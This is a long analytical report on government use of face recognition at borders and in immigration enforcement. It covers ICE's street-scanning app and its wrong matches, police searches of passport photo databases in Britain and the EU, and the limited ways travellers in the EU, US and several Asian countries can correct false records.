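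Someone stopped without papers may be better off with a quick scan than with a night in detention while officers make enquiries. According to the Illinois complaint, agents detained Jesus Gutierrez, a Chicago resident who told them he was a citizen but had no identification on him. They handcuffed him and put him in an unmarked vehicle, then scanned his face, confirmed his citizenship and let him go. The scan ended the detention, but arguably he should not have been detained at all.

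The argument also doesn't explain why photographs are kept for 15 years. Once agents have identified someone as a citizen, they could delete the photograph the same day, as CBP does at the boarding gate. Instead, a 16-year-old citizen scanned in 2025 will be on file until 2040. The complaint describes Border Patrol agents stopping two teenagers near a high school in Aurora, Illinois. One said he was a citizen but had no identification, and an agent asked a colleague, "Can you do facial?" ABC7 Chicago's *Video shows immigration agents using facial recognition on minors* reported on scans of minors in the same city.

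### A hundred thousand scans and two wrong names

Illinois and Chicago put the number of uses at more than 100,000 between about June 2025 and January 2026, or 400 to 500 a day. Nobody has published the share that returned the wrong person. At a hypothetical error rate of one in 1,000, about 100 uses would have done so.

The known errors come from court testimony in Oregon. 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports a CBP official's account of agents scanning a woman detained in an immigration raid and getting two different names, both wrong. Truthout's *Newly Released Footage Highlights ICE’s Use of Facial Recognition Technology* describes an ICE agent's testimony in what may be the same case. The agent said the app had produced a "very similar person" named Maria, but she wasn't sure it was the same woman, and it was not.

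The agent's doubt supports the case for human review. It was also lucky that somebody scanned the woman twice and got two names, because a single wrong name would have looked just like a correct one. ICE has described the app's result as a "definitive" determination of a person's immigration status, which gives officers a reason not to check. In the labelling experiments, a "same person" label swayed people even when they had not been told to treat it as definitive.

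A judge ruled in February 2026 that the arrests Truthout describes were unlawful and that ICE agents in Oregon could no longer make arrests without warrants. The ruling did not affect the photographs.

### A lawsuit dismissed before the main question

Illinois and Chicago sued on 12 January 2026. They argue that Congress allows biometric collection inside the country only after the government has begun proceedings to remove someone, but with the app, the scan comes first. They also rely on the Illinois constitution, which expressly protects privacy and, as courts read it, protects it more broadly than the federal Fourth Amendment. Nine Democratic senators had asked ICE in September 2025 to stop using the app.

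The Illinois Attorney General's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenges face scanning as a "Biometric Scanning Policy", along with roving patrols, warrantless arrests and the use of riot-control weapons. The government moved to dismiss the whole complaint on 16 March, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security*.

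Judge Sara Ellis granted the motion on 30 November 2026. According to the Chicago Sun-Times, quoted by Miller (2026) in *Isabel's afternoon roundup*, she found that the state and city had not shown standing (the right to bring the case) because they sued after many agents had moved on and could only speculate about future misconduct. Focal News' *Federal Judge Dismisses Illinois and Chicago Lawsuit Over Operation Midway Blitz* (2026) adds that an appeals court had thrown out her earlier order limiting agents' use of force, so she doubted she could grant the order the plaintiffs wanted. She wrote that she "does not condone" the government's actions.

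The reported reasons do not cover whether the scans are lawful. The plaintiffs have until 1 February to file again, and the judge advised them to concentrate on policies in which they have a direct interest and which agents are actively enforcing. The face-scanning claim might do better than the others on enforcement if agents are still using the app in Illinois. Showing a direct interest is harder, because the people with the most obvious interest are the residents whom agents photographed, and most of them may not know what happened to the picture.

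### Local police, and back to the border

CBP released an app called Mobile Identify in November 2025 for local police who carry out immigration work under agreements with ICE. By February, Just Futures Law had noted that it was no longer in Google's app store. On 5 June 2026, *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) revealed the larger plan, based on another internal privacy form. The form calls the app the ICE Task Force Module and gives a launch date of 24 September 2025, although it also describes the project as still in development. Two weeks later, *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) reported that some officers already had such a tool.

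ICE had more than 1,300 agreements with over 1,100 agencies by early 2026. Under the plan, an officer on an ordinary patrol could photograph someone and receive a text message with either an instruction not to detain the person for ICE or a reference code for getting more information from ICE. If the officer sees only text, they can't compare the two faces, so the usual human check for a false match would have to happen elsewhere while the person waits.

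CBP would store every photograph for 15 years, along with the place where the officer took it, whether or not it matched anybody. The ICE privacy office accepted that some photographs would show US citizens, but it judged the existing privacy documents "sufficient currently" and approved the arrangement for three years. Nate Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union told Cox that the form ignored the harm of giving "a flawed face recognition app" to thousands of local officers. The department's inventory listed an appeal process for Mobile Fortify among several safeguards still in progress after agents had begun using the app.

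Data may also be moving in the other direction, from the street to the border. In July 2026 three people who had observed immigration operations sued DHS, alleging that it had illegally recorded them and then cancelled their trusted-traveller status, according to Raw Story's *Trump DHS accused of scanning peaceful protesters' faces* (2026). *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026) uses court records from Maine to show how ICE's data on a person can reach CBP's screening. The allegation about the cancelled memberships remains unproven. If it is true, a traveller could get a longer inspection at the airport because she had observed an immigration operation, even if her face matched her passport.

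### Would one-to-one gates have prevented the app?

Even if the United States had required every airport check to be one-to-one, comparing the traveller with the photograph in the passport chip, the visa photographs, immigration files and trusted-traveller photographs would still exist, because people submit them with their applications. ICE could still have wanted an app to search them.

ICE's face recognition app would have been harder to build if US airports had only compared travellers' faces with the photos on their passport chips. Those comparisons don't require a central service that can take a face from any camera and find a name within seconds. The United States had built such a service for its airports with software from NEC, and the Department of Homeland Security's inventory also lists NEC as the vendor for the app's CBP matching. The choice of one-to-many matching at the gate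 therefore made the reuse quicker and cheaper. That choice probably wasn't essential, since ICE also contracted in September 2025 with Clearview AI, a private company that sells face searches.

Shorter retention would have limited the app more. If the government had deleted photographs once a visa expired or a traveller had left, the app would have had far fewer faces to search. It would still have found everyone whose file was open, including people with a current visa or a pending application.

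### British police and the passport file

British e-gates are a clearer test because they kept comparing each traveller's face with the photograph on their passport chip while police searches of passport photographs increased.

The Home Office keeps the photographs people submit with passport applications, partly to catch anyone applying twice under different names. The first new use of these photographs was to help police identify people in pictures from criminal investigations. This use drew little notice until October 2023, when the policing minister, Chris Philp, said publicly that he wanted police to be able to search passport photographs along with other national databases.

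The campaign groups Big Brother Watch and Privacy International published figures on these searches in August 2025, after freedom of information requests. Searches of passport photographs for police rose from two in 2020 to 417 in 2023. Searches of immigration photographs rose from 16 in 2023 to 102 in 2024. According to the groups, the passport collection holds about 58 million images and the immigration collection about 92 million.

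A few hundred searches a year is a small number for a country with more than 40 police forces, which suggests that police kept the tool for particular cases. But each search runs against the whole collection. The 417 searches in 2023 involved about 24 billion comparisons, nearly all with people whom nobody suspected of anything. At a false match rate of one in a million, each search would wrongly put about 58 people above the match threshold. The harm depends on how carefully investigators treat the list of candidates.

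No Act of Parliament expressly gives police this power. They rely on their general common law duty to prevent and detect crime, within the limits of data protection and human rights law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled on a challenge by Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, to South Wales Police's use of cameras that scanned crowds. It accepted that police could use the technology under the common law but found the force's use unlawful, partly because its rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The campaign groups argue that searches of passport photographs are worse in one respect, because the public and Parliament didn't know about them. They wrote to the Home Office and the Metropolitan Police threatening legal action.

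Police could answer that they have always been able to ask the Passport Office for a named suspect's photograph, and that identifying a rapist from an image is at least as good a reason to search. That is a fair case for allowing the searches under published conditions, such as a minimum seriousness of offence, but it doesn't justify searching without them. The government accepted at least part of the criticism in December 2025, when it opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework for police facial recognition. The consultation closed in February 2026.

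The police searched the photographs that people had sent in with their applications, so they could find a traveller who had never used an e-gate as easily as one who used them every week. Restricting the e-gates would therefore have made no difference. However, Britain's new contactless gates give the government another reason to hold the photographs centrally and to have software that can search them quickly.

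### Police access written into the Entry/Exit System

In Europe, the law that created the entry and exit system also gives police access to its data. The European Commission first proposed the system in 2013, mainly to find people who overstay, and left police access to be considered after two years of operation. Its revised proposal of 2016 included police access from the start, and legislators adopted that version in 2017, so the system's purpose had expanded before it registered any travellers.

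Biometric data collected for one purpose has been put to other uses before. Eurodac, the EU's database of asylum seekers' fingerprints, began operating in 2003 to show which country should handle an asylum claim. Legislators opened it to police searches from 2015.

The 2017 regulation allows a search only if the case concerns terrorism or another serious offence, meaning one that is on the European arrest warrant list and carries a maximum sentence of at least three years. The search must be necessary and proportionate in a specific case, and there must be reasonable grounds to think it will help. Investigators send a reasoned request to a central access point, an office that must act independently of them and that runs the search. In urgent cases the office can run the search at once and check the reasons within seven working days. If it then finds the search unjustified, everyone who received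 the data must erase it.

Police can search the Entry/Exit System by fingerprint or face to identify an unknown suspect or victim, but they must normally search their national databases first. If they have fingerprints, they must also search the other member states' systems first. They can also look up a known person's travel history without a biometric search.

A European investigator has to persuade another official that the search is justified, while an American agent need not be investigating a particular offence to use Mobile Fortify. The European official does not have to be a judge, however, and may work for the same police force as the investigator.

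A second EU law, from 2019, connects the databases. A shared biometric matching service holds templates from the Entry/Exit System, the visa database, Eurodac, the Schengen Information System and the register of foreigners with criminal convictions, so that one query can cover several of them. The same law creates a common identity repository, and Article 20 lets police search it with a person's live biometrics during an identity check. Police can do this only if their country has passed its own law allowing it, and only in certain cases, such as when the person has no credible document or refuses to cooperate. They may not run the search on children under 12 unless it is in the child's interest.

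Article 20 is the nearest European equivalent to Mobile Fortify. An officer in Paris or Warsaw could stop a foreign visitor who has no papers and identify her from the face image or fingerprints she gave at the airport. Unlike the American app, Article 20 is meant only for identifying the person in front of the officer, and legislators debated it in public. Whether the difference lasts will depend on national laws and on how officers interpret a refusal to cooperate.

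Little information is available yet on how often police use any of these powers. Each country and Europol, the EU's police agency, must report annually on their searches of the Entry/Exit System, including the reasons, the number of requests and the number of successful identifications. Reports are due by 30 June of the following year, so those for 2026, the first year the system was fully deployed, should arrive by mid-2027.

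Returning visitors usually get only a one-to-one check at the desk, but police can still search their faces because the images are kept in a central file. If guards compared each visitor with the photo on her passport chip and stored only a text record of the crossing, police could still trace a named person's journeys but could not use a photo to identify an unknown person. However, guards could no longer search for visitors already registered under a second identity.

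### A theft that needed no search

The 184,000 images that hackers stole in 2019 came from a test at a Texas border crossing, where cameras photographed people in their vehicles. Staff at Perceptics, a contractor that had worked on the equipment, took the images away on an unencrypted drive. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that at least 19 of them later appeared on the dark web, which ordinary browsers and search engines don't reach. CBP disclosed the breach in June 2019, suspended the company and let it return to government work a few months later.

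Nobody authorised this use of the drivers' pictures, and the thieves didn't have to search for anyone. It makes no difference to the people in the stolen pictures whether the test compared each driver with one photograph or with thousands. Encrypting the images would have helped, and so would deleting them once the engineers had finished with them. Engineers need to keep some test pictures for a while to study the software's mistakes, so even a gate that normally stores nothing may hold a large collection while it is being developed.

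Few of the travellers have suffered any harm that can be traced to the theft. A driver's picture is less useful to a thief than a password, but a face is harder to change. Software that can match the stolen pictures with other photographs has improved since 2019 and will presumably keep improving.

### Photographs that stayed on the chip

Germany comes closest to being an exception to this reuse of border face data. Its Passport Act lets authorities read the biometric data on a German passport's chip only to check the document or its holder's identity, and requires them to delete the data immediately afterwards. It also prohibits a national database of biometric data from passports. German gates have compared faces with chips for more than a decade, and there is no widely known case of police searching the images from those checks.

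The deletion rule is the obvious explanation for the lack of known reuse. Some reuse may also have gone undiscovered, though someone would have had to break the law and keep the pictures.

The protection covers the chip data and the live photograph, but not the photographs that citizens submit to local passport offices. The offices keep these, and since 2017 police and intelligence agencies have been able to retrieve them automatically for a named person. An investigator can therefore get a German traveller's photograph, but has to know whose to ask for, whereas police in Britain can search by face.

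EU law doesn't require other countries to copy this arrangement. Its passport regulation limits what authorities may do with the data on the chip. In the *Willems* case of 2015, brought by Dutch citizens who had refused to give fingerprints, the EU's Court of Justice held that the regulation didn't oblige states to guarantee that they wouldn't use the biometric data for other purposes. The court left that question to national law and other EU rules. Travellers from two member states can therefore use the same gate but have very different protection for the copies of their photographs held in their own countries.

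The American boarding gates are a partial counterexample, because an agent searching a year later can't find a citizen's photograph that CBP has deleted. Members of Global Entry don't have this protection, because the government keeps their photographs.

### Why these cases can't give a rate

A handful of cases can't show how likely a government is to reuse the photographs it stores at the border, or whether one-to-one systems are safer, because of how the cases came to light. A leaked email exposed Mobile Fortify, freedom of information requests produced the British numbers, and hackers revealed what Perceptics had kept. Countries with no such requests, or with police who don't leak, would be missing from any list of cases even if they reused photographs every day. Journalists also have no reason to write about a border agency that deleted its photographs on time.

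Even a record of no reuse among systems that delete face data would be weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose 20 such systems (an invented number) had each run for ten years without any reuse. At the usual 95% confidence level, the chance of reuse within ten years could still be as high as 14% for a system of that kind.

The comparisons within each country are more informative. In Britain the gates stayed one-to-one while police searches rose, so the type of check can't have prevented or enabled those searches. In Germany police can obtain the photographs that passport offices stored, but the gates hold nothing for them to obtain. Both comparisons suggest that police use depends on whether the images are stored. However, Britain and Germany also differ in their laws and in how much their citizens object to central databases, and those differences may have led to both the storage rules and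 the restraint in police use.

To estimate how often border face data is put to other uses, researchers would need to list border systems when they open, before anyone knows which will gain new uses, and record what each one stores, for how long and who can search it. They could then count the new uses every few years. The Entry/Exit System would be a good place to start because it is new, and the 29 countries that run it follow the same regulation but have different national laws on what the police may do.

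## What a traveller can do about a wrong result

An officer can usually correct a gate's wrongful rejection in a few minutes, but correcting a false entry in a border database may take weeks of letters and proof that the traveller was somewhere else. EU law sets the authorities a deadline and lets the traveller go to court and claim compensation. American law offers most foreign visitors little more than an online form, and the data protection laws of Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and India do little to bind border agencies.

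### Six steps and three kinds of mistake

To put a mistake right, a traveller has to learn that an automated result played a part, see the record, get it corrected, challenge any decision based on it, stop other authorities from using it, and recover her losses. How hard each step is depends on what went wrong.

| Step | A gate wrongly rejects her | A watchlist search wrongly flags her | Her travel record is false |
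|---|---|---|---|
| Learn of it | At once, though perhaps without a reason | Officers may not mention a list | Often on the next trip |
| See the record | There may be none | The record is about somebody else | The border agency holds it |
| Correct it | A newer passport photograph may help | Officials must tell her apart from the listed person | She must prove where she was |
| Challenge the decision | An officer looks again | She needs an appeal if officers turn her away | She needs an appeal against a fine, ban or refusal |
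| Stop further use | Nothing to stop if the gate keeps nothing | The same alert can recur on every trip | Every copy needs correcting |
| Recover the cost | A missed flight | A missed flight, hours of questioning | Legal fees, cancelled trips |

### Correcting a European travel record

Travellers have the fullest set of rights under the Entry/Exit System (EES), whatever their nationality. The EES regulation (consolidated version, EUR-Lex, 2021) requires guards to give visitors written information when first opening their file, including police access to the data, how long the system keeps them, and how to ask for a correction.

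The regulation doesn't require anyone to tell a visitor later that a face comparison failed, or that the system now lists her as an overstayer. If there is no exit on file when her permitted stay runs out, the system automatically flags the record and adds her to a list for the authorities. The novelist Jojo Moyes learned of her missing exit from Portugal about five months afterwards, at a passport desk in Marseille.

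A visitor can ask any country in the system to show, correct, complete or erase her data, and that country must reply within 45 days. If it has to consult the country responsible for the data, it must do so within seven days, and the other country then has 30 days to check. If Moyes had asked France about Portugal's missing entry, the two countries would have had 37 days to find out whether she was right and another eight to answer her. If officials agree that the data are wrong, they must correct them and confirm this in writing; otherwise, they must explain why in writing and tell her how to complain or sue.

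The Dutch border police, the Marechaussee, say in *Incorrect or missing registration in the Entry/Exit System (EES)* that they may need the full 45 days because of the volume of requests, and that they may not be able to change the data immediately because parts of the system aren't yet available. An authority could therefore reply on time and accept that a record is wrong, but still leave it in place while the visitor travels again.

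The evidence required is the other obstacle. The Dutch ask for a copy of the passport and for boarding passes or similar proof. Pasola reported that Portugal wanted a passport copy certified by a lawyer. Under the regulation, a request needs to contain only the minimum information that identifies the person, and officials may ask for fingerprints only if they seriously doubt the applicant's identity. Preventing strangers from altering somebody else's file is a fair concern, but the Dutch do not ask for a certified copy.

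Guards can fix some errors at the desk. If the system has no record that a visitor entered, guards may presume that she has overstayed. She can rebut this with credible evidence, such as tickets, and the guards must then fill in the missing data. The traveller whom guards held for two hours between Serbia and Romania, after the system failed to record an entry at Folkestone, was probably in this position. If a system failure prevents guards from storing anything electronically, they must stamp the passport, which gives the visitor her own proof.

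Guards have to know the procedure, and in 2024 many didn't. Research for the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *The entry/exit system and fundamental rights*, guidance for the officials who run the system, included a survey of 177 border guards at nine crossing points. In the previous year, 27% had found mistakes in the Schengen Information System or other databases more than six times, and about one in five had found them two to five times. Many didn't know how to correct data in the new system, and 45% wanted training on it. The research predates the system's launch, so guards may know more now. But in 2026 some were looking up the rules on their phones while they wrongly registered residents of Gibraltar.

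Correcting the central file may not be enough, because the regulation lets each country keep its own copy of the text data it entered for as long as the central system does. The Agency for Fundamental Rights also warns that inaccurate EES data could affect a person's asylum or immigration case, because the EU is linking its databases. A visitor can ask officials to restrict the use of her data while they resolve the problem. The regulation also forbids giving the data to other countries or companies except in narrow cases, such as proving someone's identity for deportation.

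Anyone who suffers damage from unlawful processing, or from an act that breaches the regulation, can claim compensation from the country responsible. Damage includes distress as well as financial loss, and the country avoids liability only if it proves that it was in no way responsible. The claim follows that country's own law, so a British visitor might have to sue in Portugal. If an airport lost the record of her exit while it was lawfully using the older system to clear a queue, Portugal could argue that it had broken no rule. Her best answer would be that the regulation separately requires accurate data.

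If a country refuses a correction or misses the deadline, the visitor can go to court there, with help from its data protection authority. Most complaints belong with the national data protection authorities, because they supervise the border guards. The European Data Protection Supervisor audits eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs the central system (EDPS, 2025).

Those national authorities must publish each year how many people asked for corrections and how many records changed as a result. The system became fully operational only in April 2026, so figures for a complete year can't appear before 2027. Until then, the best indications of demand are the Dutch remark about volume and Gibraltar's 895 reports. The European Commission expects about 300 million crossings a year. At an invented rate of one false record per 10,000 crossings, that would mean 30,000 false records a year.

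### When Europe turns someone away

The Schengen Borders Code, the EU's general law on border checks, requires officers who refuse entry to give their reasons on a standard form. The traveller may appeal, but the appeal doesn't suspend the refusal, so she normally flies home and pursues the case from there through a lawyer. If she wins, she is entitled to have the refusal corrected in the system.

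Moyes had nothing of this kind to appeal, because she had received only a warning. Correcting the record was her only route.

A wrong watchlist hit is harder to contest. *Chapter IX Data Protection* of the rules on the Schengen Information System gives people from outside the EU the right to written notice of an alert about them, with the decision behind it. Countries can withhold the notice under national law to protect security or a criminal investigation. The right belongs to the person on the list, so a traveller whose face or name merely resembles that person's is not owed a notice.

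If a wanted person has been using a traveller's identity, the Schengen rules let officials add the traveller's details to the alert, with her consent, so that guards can tell the two apart and avoid stopping her by mistake. The police database then holds more information about her.

EU judges have limited how much a government may keep secret. In 2005 Britain, then a member state, refused entry on national security grounds to a man known as ZZ, a citizen of both France and Algeria. The Court of Justice held in 2013 that Britain had to tell him at least the essence of the case against him, although the evidence itself could stay secret. That ruling concerned an EU citizen. In 2020 the court decided that a country refusing a foreign visitor a visa because another member state objects must name that state and the ground of its objection, so the visitor can at least find out which country to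 challenge.

### An explanation that e-gates probably don't owe

Under the AI Act, a person can also demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). This right applies only if an authority has based a decision on the system's output, the decision has legal or similarly serious effects, and the system is on the Act's high-risk list.

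The ordinary one-to-one gate is probably not on that list, so a traveller it rejects has no such right. A one-to-many search by border police is on it, but a traveller wrongly flagged and released after two hours may struggle to show that anyone took a decision with serious effects. National law can also make exceptions.

The timing weakens the right further. The high-risk duties start in December 2027, but Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* lists a longer transition for the EU's large shared databases, which include the EES. Their AI components have until the end of 2030 to comply if they were in service before August 2027. A visitor refused entry after an EES face search in 2028 may therefore be unable to rely on the Act.

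The GDPR contains an older right to an explanation. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, argues that the AI Act's version matters only where the GDPR doesn't already provide one. In 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how the procedure had used her data, and that a mathematical formula wouldn't be enough.

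The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, and at a border an officer decides whether to refuse entry. But in a 2023 case about credit scores, the court treated the score itself as the automated decision because lenders relied on it so heavily. A refused traveller could argue the same about a mismatch if the officer did little more than adopt it. The argument would be weak if the officer had questioned her and checked her other documents. No ruling has yet settled how this reasoning applies to a border gate.

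### Twenty-six thousand American requests

In the United States, DHS's *Collection of Biometric Data From Aliens* (2025), the rule behind the airport cameras, refers travellers delayed by a mismatch to the border agency's information centre or to the Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (TRIP). Signs and leaflets at some ports also give this information.

People can apply to TRIP if they were delayed or refused when boarding or crossing the border, if they were given extra screening, or if they think someone violated their rights. Congress required a "timely and fair process" for people wrongly identified as a threat, and the programme opened in 2007. The Transportation Security Administration runs it and consults other bodies, including the border agency, the State Department and the FBI's Terrorist Screening Center.

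DHS expects about 26,000 requests a year, according to its late-2025 *Information Collection Supporting Statement*. Ten full-time staff handle them, working a total of 20,870 hours a year, or 48 minutes per request, not counting the other agencies' time. After testing the form on five people, DHS halved its estimate of the time applicants need to fill it in, to about half an hour.

The filing doesn't estimate how long a case takes or how many end in a correction. DHS plans two satisfaction surveys and expects one applicant in ten to answer each. It has said in the past that about 98% of applicants have no connection to the terrorist watchlist. This suggests that nearly all of them are innocent, but it doesn't show how many stopped being delayed after applying.

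Applicants receive a Redress Control Number, which they can add to airline bookings. DHS's *Step 3*, an archived page from 2016, gave them 30 days to send supporting documents. In the most familiar case, a traveller shares a name with someone on a list, and the number helps the software that checks passengers' names tell them apart. The number would probably do little for a traveller whom face recognition confuses with somebody else, because it doesn't make the two faces look any less alike.

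### Who counts as an individual

The Privacy Act of 1974, the main US law on government files, lets US citizens and lawful permanent residents see and correct records about themselves, and sue if an agency refuses. It does not cover foreign tourists, students and temporary workers, who are most of the people whose photographs the government may keep for up to 75 years.

A 2016 law, the Judicial Redress Act, extends some of these rights to citizens of designated countries, including most of the EU. It covers records that those countries, or companies in them, passed to American agencies for law enforcement, so it doesn't cover a photograph that a camera in New York takes of a Portuguese passenger.

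Citizens face a different barrier, because the Privacy Act lets agencies exempt law enforcement records from its access and correction rules, and DHS has exempted much of the data it uses to inspect and screen travellers. DHS promises to consider requests case by case, so a citizen may get a correction but can't insist on one.

Anyone, including foreigners, can request records under the Freedom of Information Act, and the border agency recommends this in its rule for travellers who feel unduly delayed. The law lets people see documents, with exceptions for law enforcement, but gives them no right to correct the records.

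Compensation is even harder to get. Under the Privacy Act, a citizen must show that the agency acted intentionally or wilfully, and in 2012 the Supreme Court limited damages to proven financial loss. In 2022 it also refused to let a man sue a Border Patrol agent personally for excessive force, saying that Congress should decide whether to allow such claims. Visitors frightened into staying at home, like the couple who had left through Bilbao, could at least try to claim for distress in Europe, but the Privacy Act would not compensate them for it even if they were American.

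Officers can also order some arriving foreigners to leave without a hearing before a judge, if they find that the person lied or lacks valid documents. A supervisor must approve the order, which bars the person from returning for five years. A finding of fraud, such as using someone else's passport, can bar the person for life unless the government grants a waiver. Before they travel, visitors using the Visa Waiver Program give up most rights to contest a refusal. If an officer wrongly believed a mismatch, the traveller would have very little time to prove the mistake and almost no chance to do so in court.

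### How American judges see a delay

Most lawsuits about wrong watchlist results have depended on whether a delay counts as a legal harm. In 2017 a federal appeals court in Cincinnati ruled against two American citizens from Michigan, one of whom said he had missed countless flights because of extra screening. The court thought the burden on their right to travel was too slight. Appeals courts in Denver and Richmond reached similar conclusions in 2019 and 2021. In the Richmond case, a lower court had ruled for 23 citizens, finding the government's redress procedure inadequate. The appeals judges reversed that ruling, partly because many travellers put up with long waits at airports and borders.

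This makes sense, since courts would face too many cases if every airport delay counted as a constitutional injury. But it does little to protect people who are delayed on every trip. None of these decisions depended on the lists being accurate, so the same reasoning would apply to a traveller whom software had flagged by mistake.

Travellers have better remedies when the government stops them from flying altogether. In 2014 a judge in Oregon found the redress process for the No Fly List unconstitutional because people couldn't learn whether or why they were on it. The government changed the process for citizens and permanent residents, who can now find out whether they are listed and sometimes get an unclassified summary of the reasons. An appeals court upheld the new version in 2019. Most redress schemes neglect to stop a mistake from recurring, but in 2024 the Supreme Court allowed Yonas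 Fikre, an American whom the government had taken off the list, to continue his case because officials hadn't shown that they wouldn't list him again for the same reasons.

The clearest example of a false record is the case of Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, whom police arrested when she tried to board a flight at San Francisco in January 2005. An FBI agent had misread the instructions on a form and ticked the wrong boxes, which put her on the No Fly List; no algorithm was involved. She sued, and in 2014 a judge ordered the government to correct every record that the mistake had affected. Getting that order took nine years, a trial and a legal team, and the government still refused her a visa.

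### Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and India

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act gives people the right to see and correct the data companies hold about them, but it places no obligations on public agencies such as the Immigration and Checkpoints Authority, which runs the passport-free lanes at Changi Airport. A separate law on public-sector data makes it a crime for officials to misuse data, but it gives travellers no way to correct a record.

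The Immigration Act also bars courts from reviewing the authority's decisions except on whether it followed the required procedure, so a judge couldn't consider whether the software had identified the right person. A foreigner refused entry can write to the authority and ask it to reconsider. Since early 2026 Singapore has also been able to tell airlines not to let a person board, so a traveller may learn of the refusal at a foreign airport from airline staff who had no part in the decision.

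The UAE's federal data protection law of 2021 doesn't cover government data, the authorities that handle them, or personal data held by security and judicial bodies, so it doesn't apply to the smart tunnel and corridor in Dubai. Residents can check online with Dubai's police for criminal cases over debts, a common cause of travel bans there. A visitor who suspects that an immigration list is wrong has to apply to the authorities that keep it, and the entry law doesn't clearly give her an independent hearing.

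India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 applies to the state, but the government can exempt any agency on grounds that include security and public order. The rights to see and correct data belong mainly to people who consented to its use, and a state agency doesn't need consent to carry out its legal functions. A compulsory face check at passport control would therefore give travellers few rights even if the border agency had no exemption. A traveller who signs up for India's voluntary fast-track e-gates might have a better claim to them. Under rules published in November 2025, most of the Act's duties were to start 18 months later. Fines go to the state, and the Act provides no compensation for the people affected.

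Under India's Immigration and Foreigners Act of 2025, an immigration officer's decision to refuse a foreigner entry on grounds such as national security is final. High Courts can still review officials' conduct under the constitution. Foreigners have no constitutional right to enter, so a court is more likely to examine whether the officer acted lawfully than to order the traveller's admission.

None of the three countries appears to publish regular figures on how many complaints it receives about automated border checks, how long these take to resolve or how often the traveller turns out to be right. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether errors are rare or travellers lack places to complain.

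### Whether an officer can settle it on the spot

Supporters of lighter rules for verification can argue that it needs less redress because the traveller, the passport and an officer are all in the same place. They are right about the most common mistake at a chip gate, which is rejecting a traveller who is using her own passport. An officer compares her face again, asks some questions and lets her through. If the gate deletes the images, no wrong record remains, so a formal right of correction would not help her. She may still have missed a connection, and she is unlikely to get compensation for it.

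The argument covers the American boarding gate just as well, though that gate searches hundreds of faces.

An officer's check doesn't protect the traveller if the officer also gets it wrong. Suppose guards at an EU border conclude from a mismatch that a visa-free visitor's passport is false. They refuse her entry, and the EES regulation requires them to record the refusal's date, place and reason. If she has no biometric data on file, they must also add her facial image and fingerprints. After one failed one-to-one check, guards at every other external border could then see the refusal in a central database for three years. The experiments with passport officers suggest that a second look may not always correct the first.

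If a gate wrongly accepts someone else using a traveller's passport, the traveller can't object on the spot because she isn't there. A correct match doesn't help a visitor whose Entry/Exit System (EES) file is missing an exit. The officer can see the traveller and her boarding card, but correcting the file may take 45 days.

Deleting photographs protects privacy but can make these mistakes harder to prove. If an impostor uses a stolen passport at a gate that keeps no pictures, the owner can't point to a photograph of somebody else. The US border agency deletes live photographs of citizens within 12 hours, so the picture will be gone if a citizen complains to TRIP a month after a mismatch. Keeping everybody's pictures longer would sacrifice too much privacy, since few travellers ever need them. An agency could instead let a traveller ask on the spot for her own image and the software's result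 to be kept in a sealed file until the complaint is over. This would help someone who knows about the problem at the time, but not the owner of the stolen passport.

A simpler improvement would be to log the result of each face comparison. The EES regulation requires logs of who searched the system, when, why and with what data, but it doesn't list the match result among the required contents. A data protection authority could therefore tell from the log alone that a guard had run a comparison, but not whether it had failed.

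### Why governments keep these rights narrow

Governments have long treated the admission of foreigners as a matter of sovereignty. A visitor has no general right to enter another country, so on this view she has no right to a full hearing when it turns her away. If every refused passenger could stay until a court had ruled, airports would also need large waiting areas, and many people would appeal just to get in. These problems justify removing someone before her appeal, but not refusing to correct her record afterwards.

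Officials most often cite security as their reason for withholding an explanation. Someone who learns that she is on a watchlist can change her name, route or plans, and the reasons for the listing may reveal an informant. American redress letters generally don't disclose whether a person was on a list, and Britain's Border Force says that it can't always explain why a gate referred someone. In ZZ, the court accepted that evidence may stay secret, and American judges have accepted this too.

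A failed face comparison reveals nothing about any list. But if officers told every traveller whose face had failed to match, those who were stopped and told nothing would know that something else had stopped them. Border agencies can reasonably worry about this on the day of travel. The worry is much smaller weeks later, when a traveller asks in writing, and it disappears if the agency also sends a few travellers to an officer at random, because a traveller who was told nothing might then have been picked by chance.
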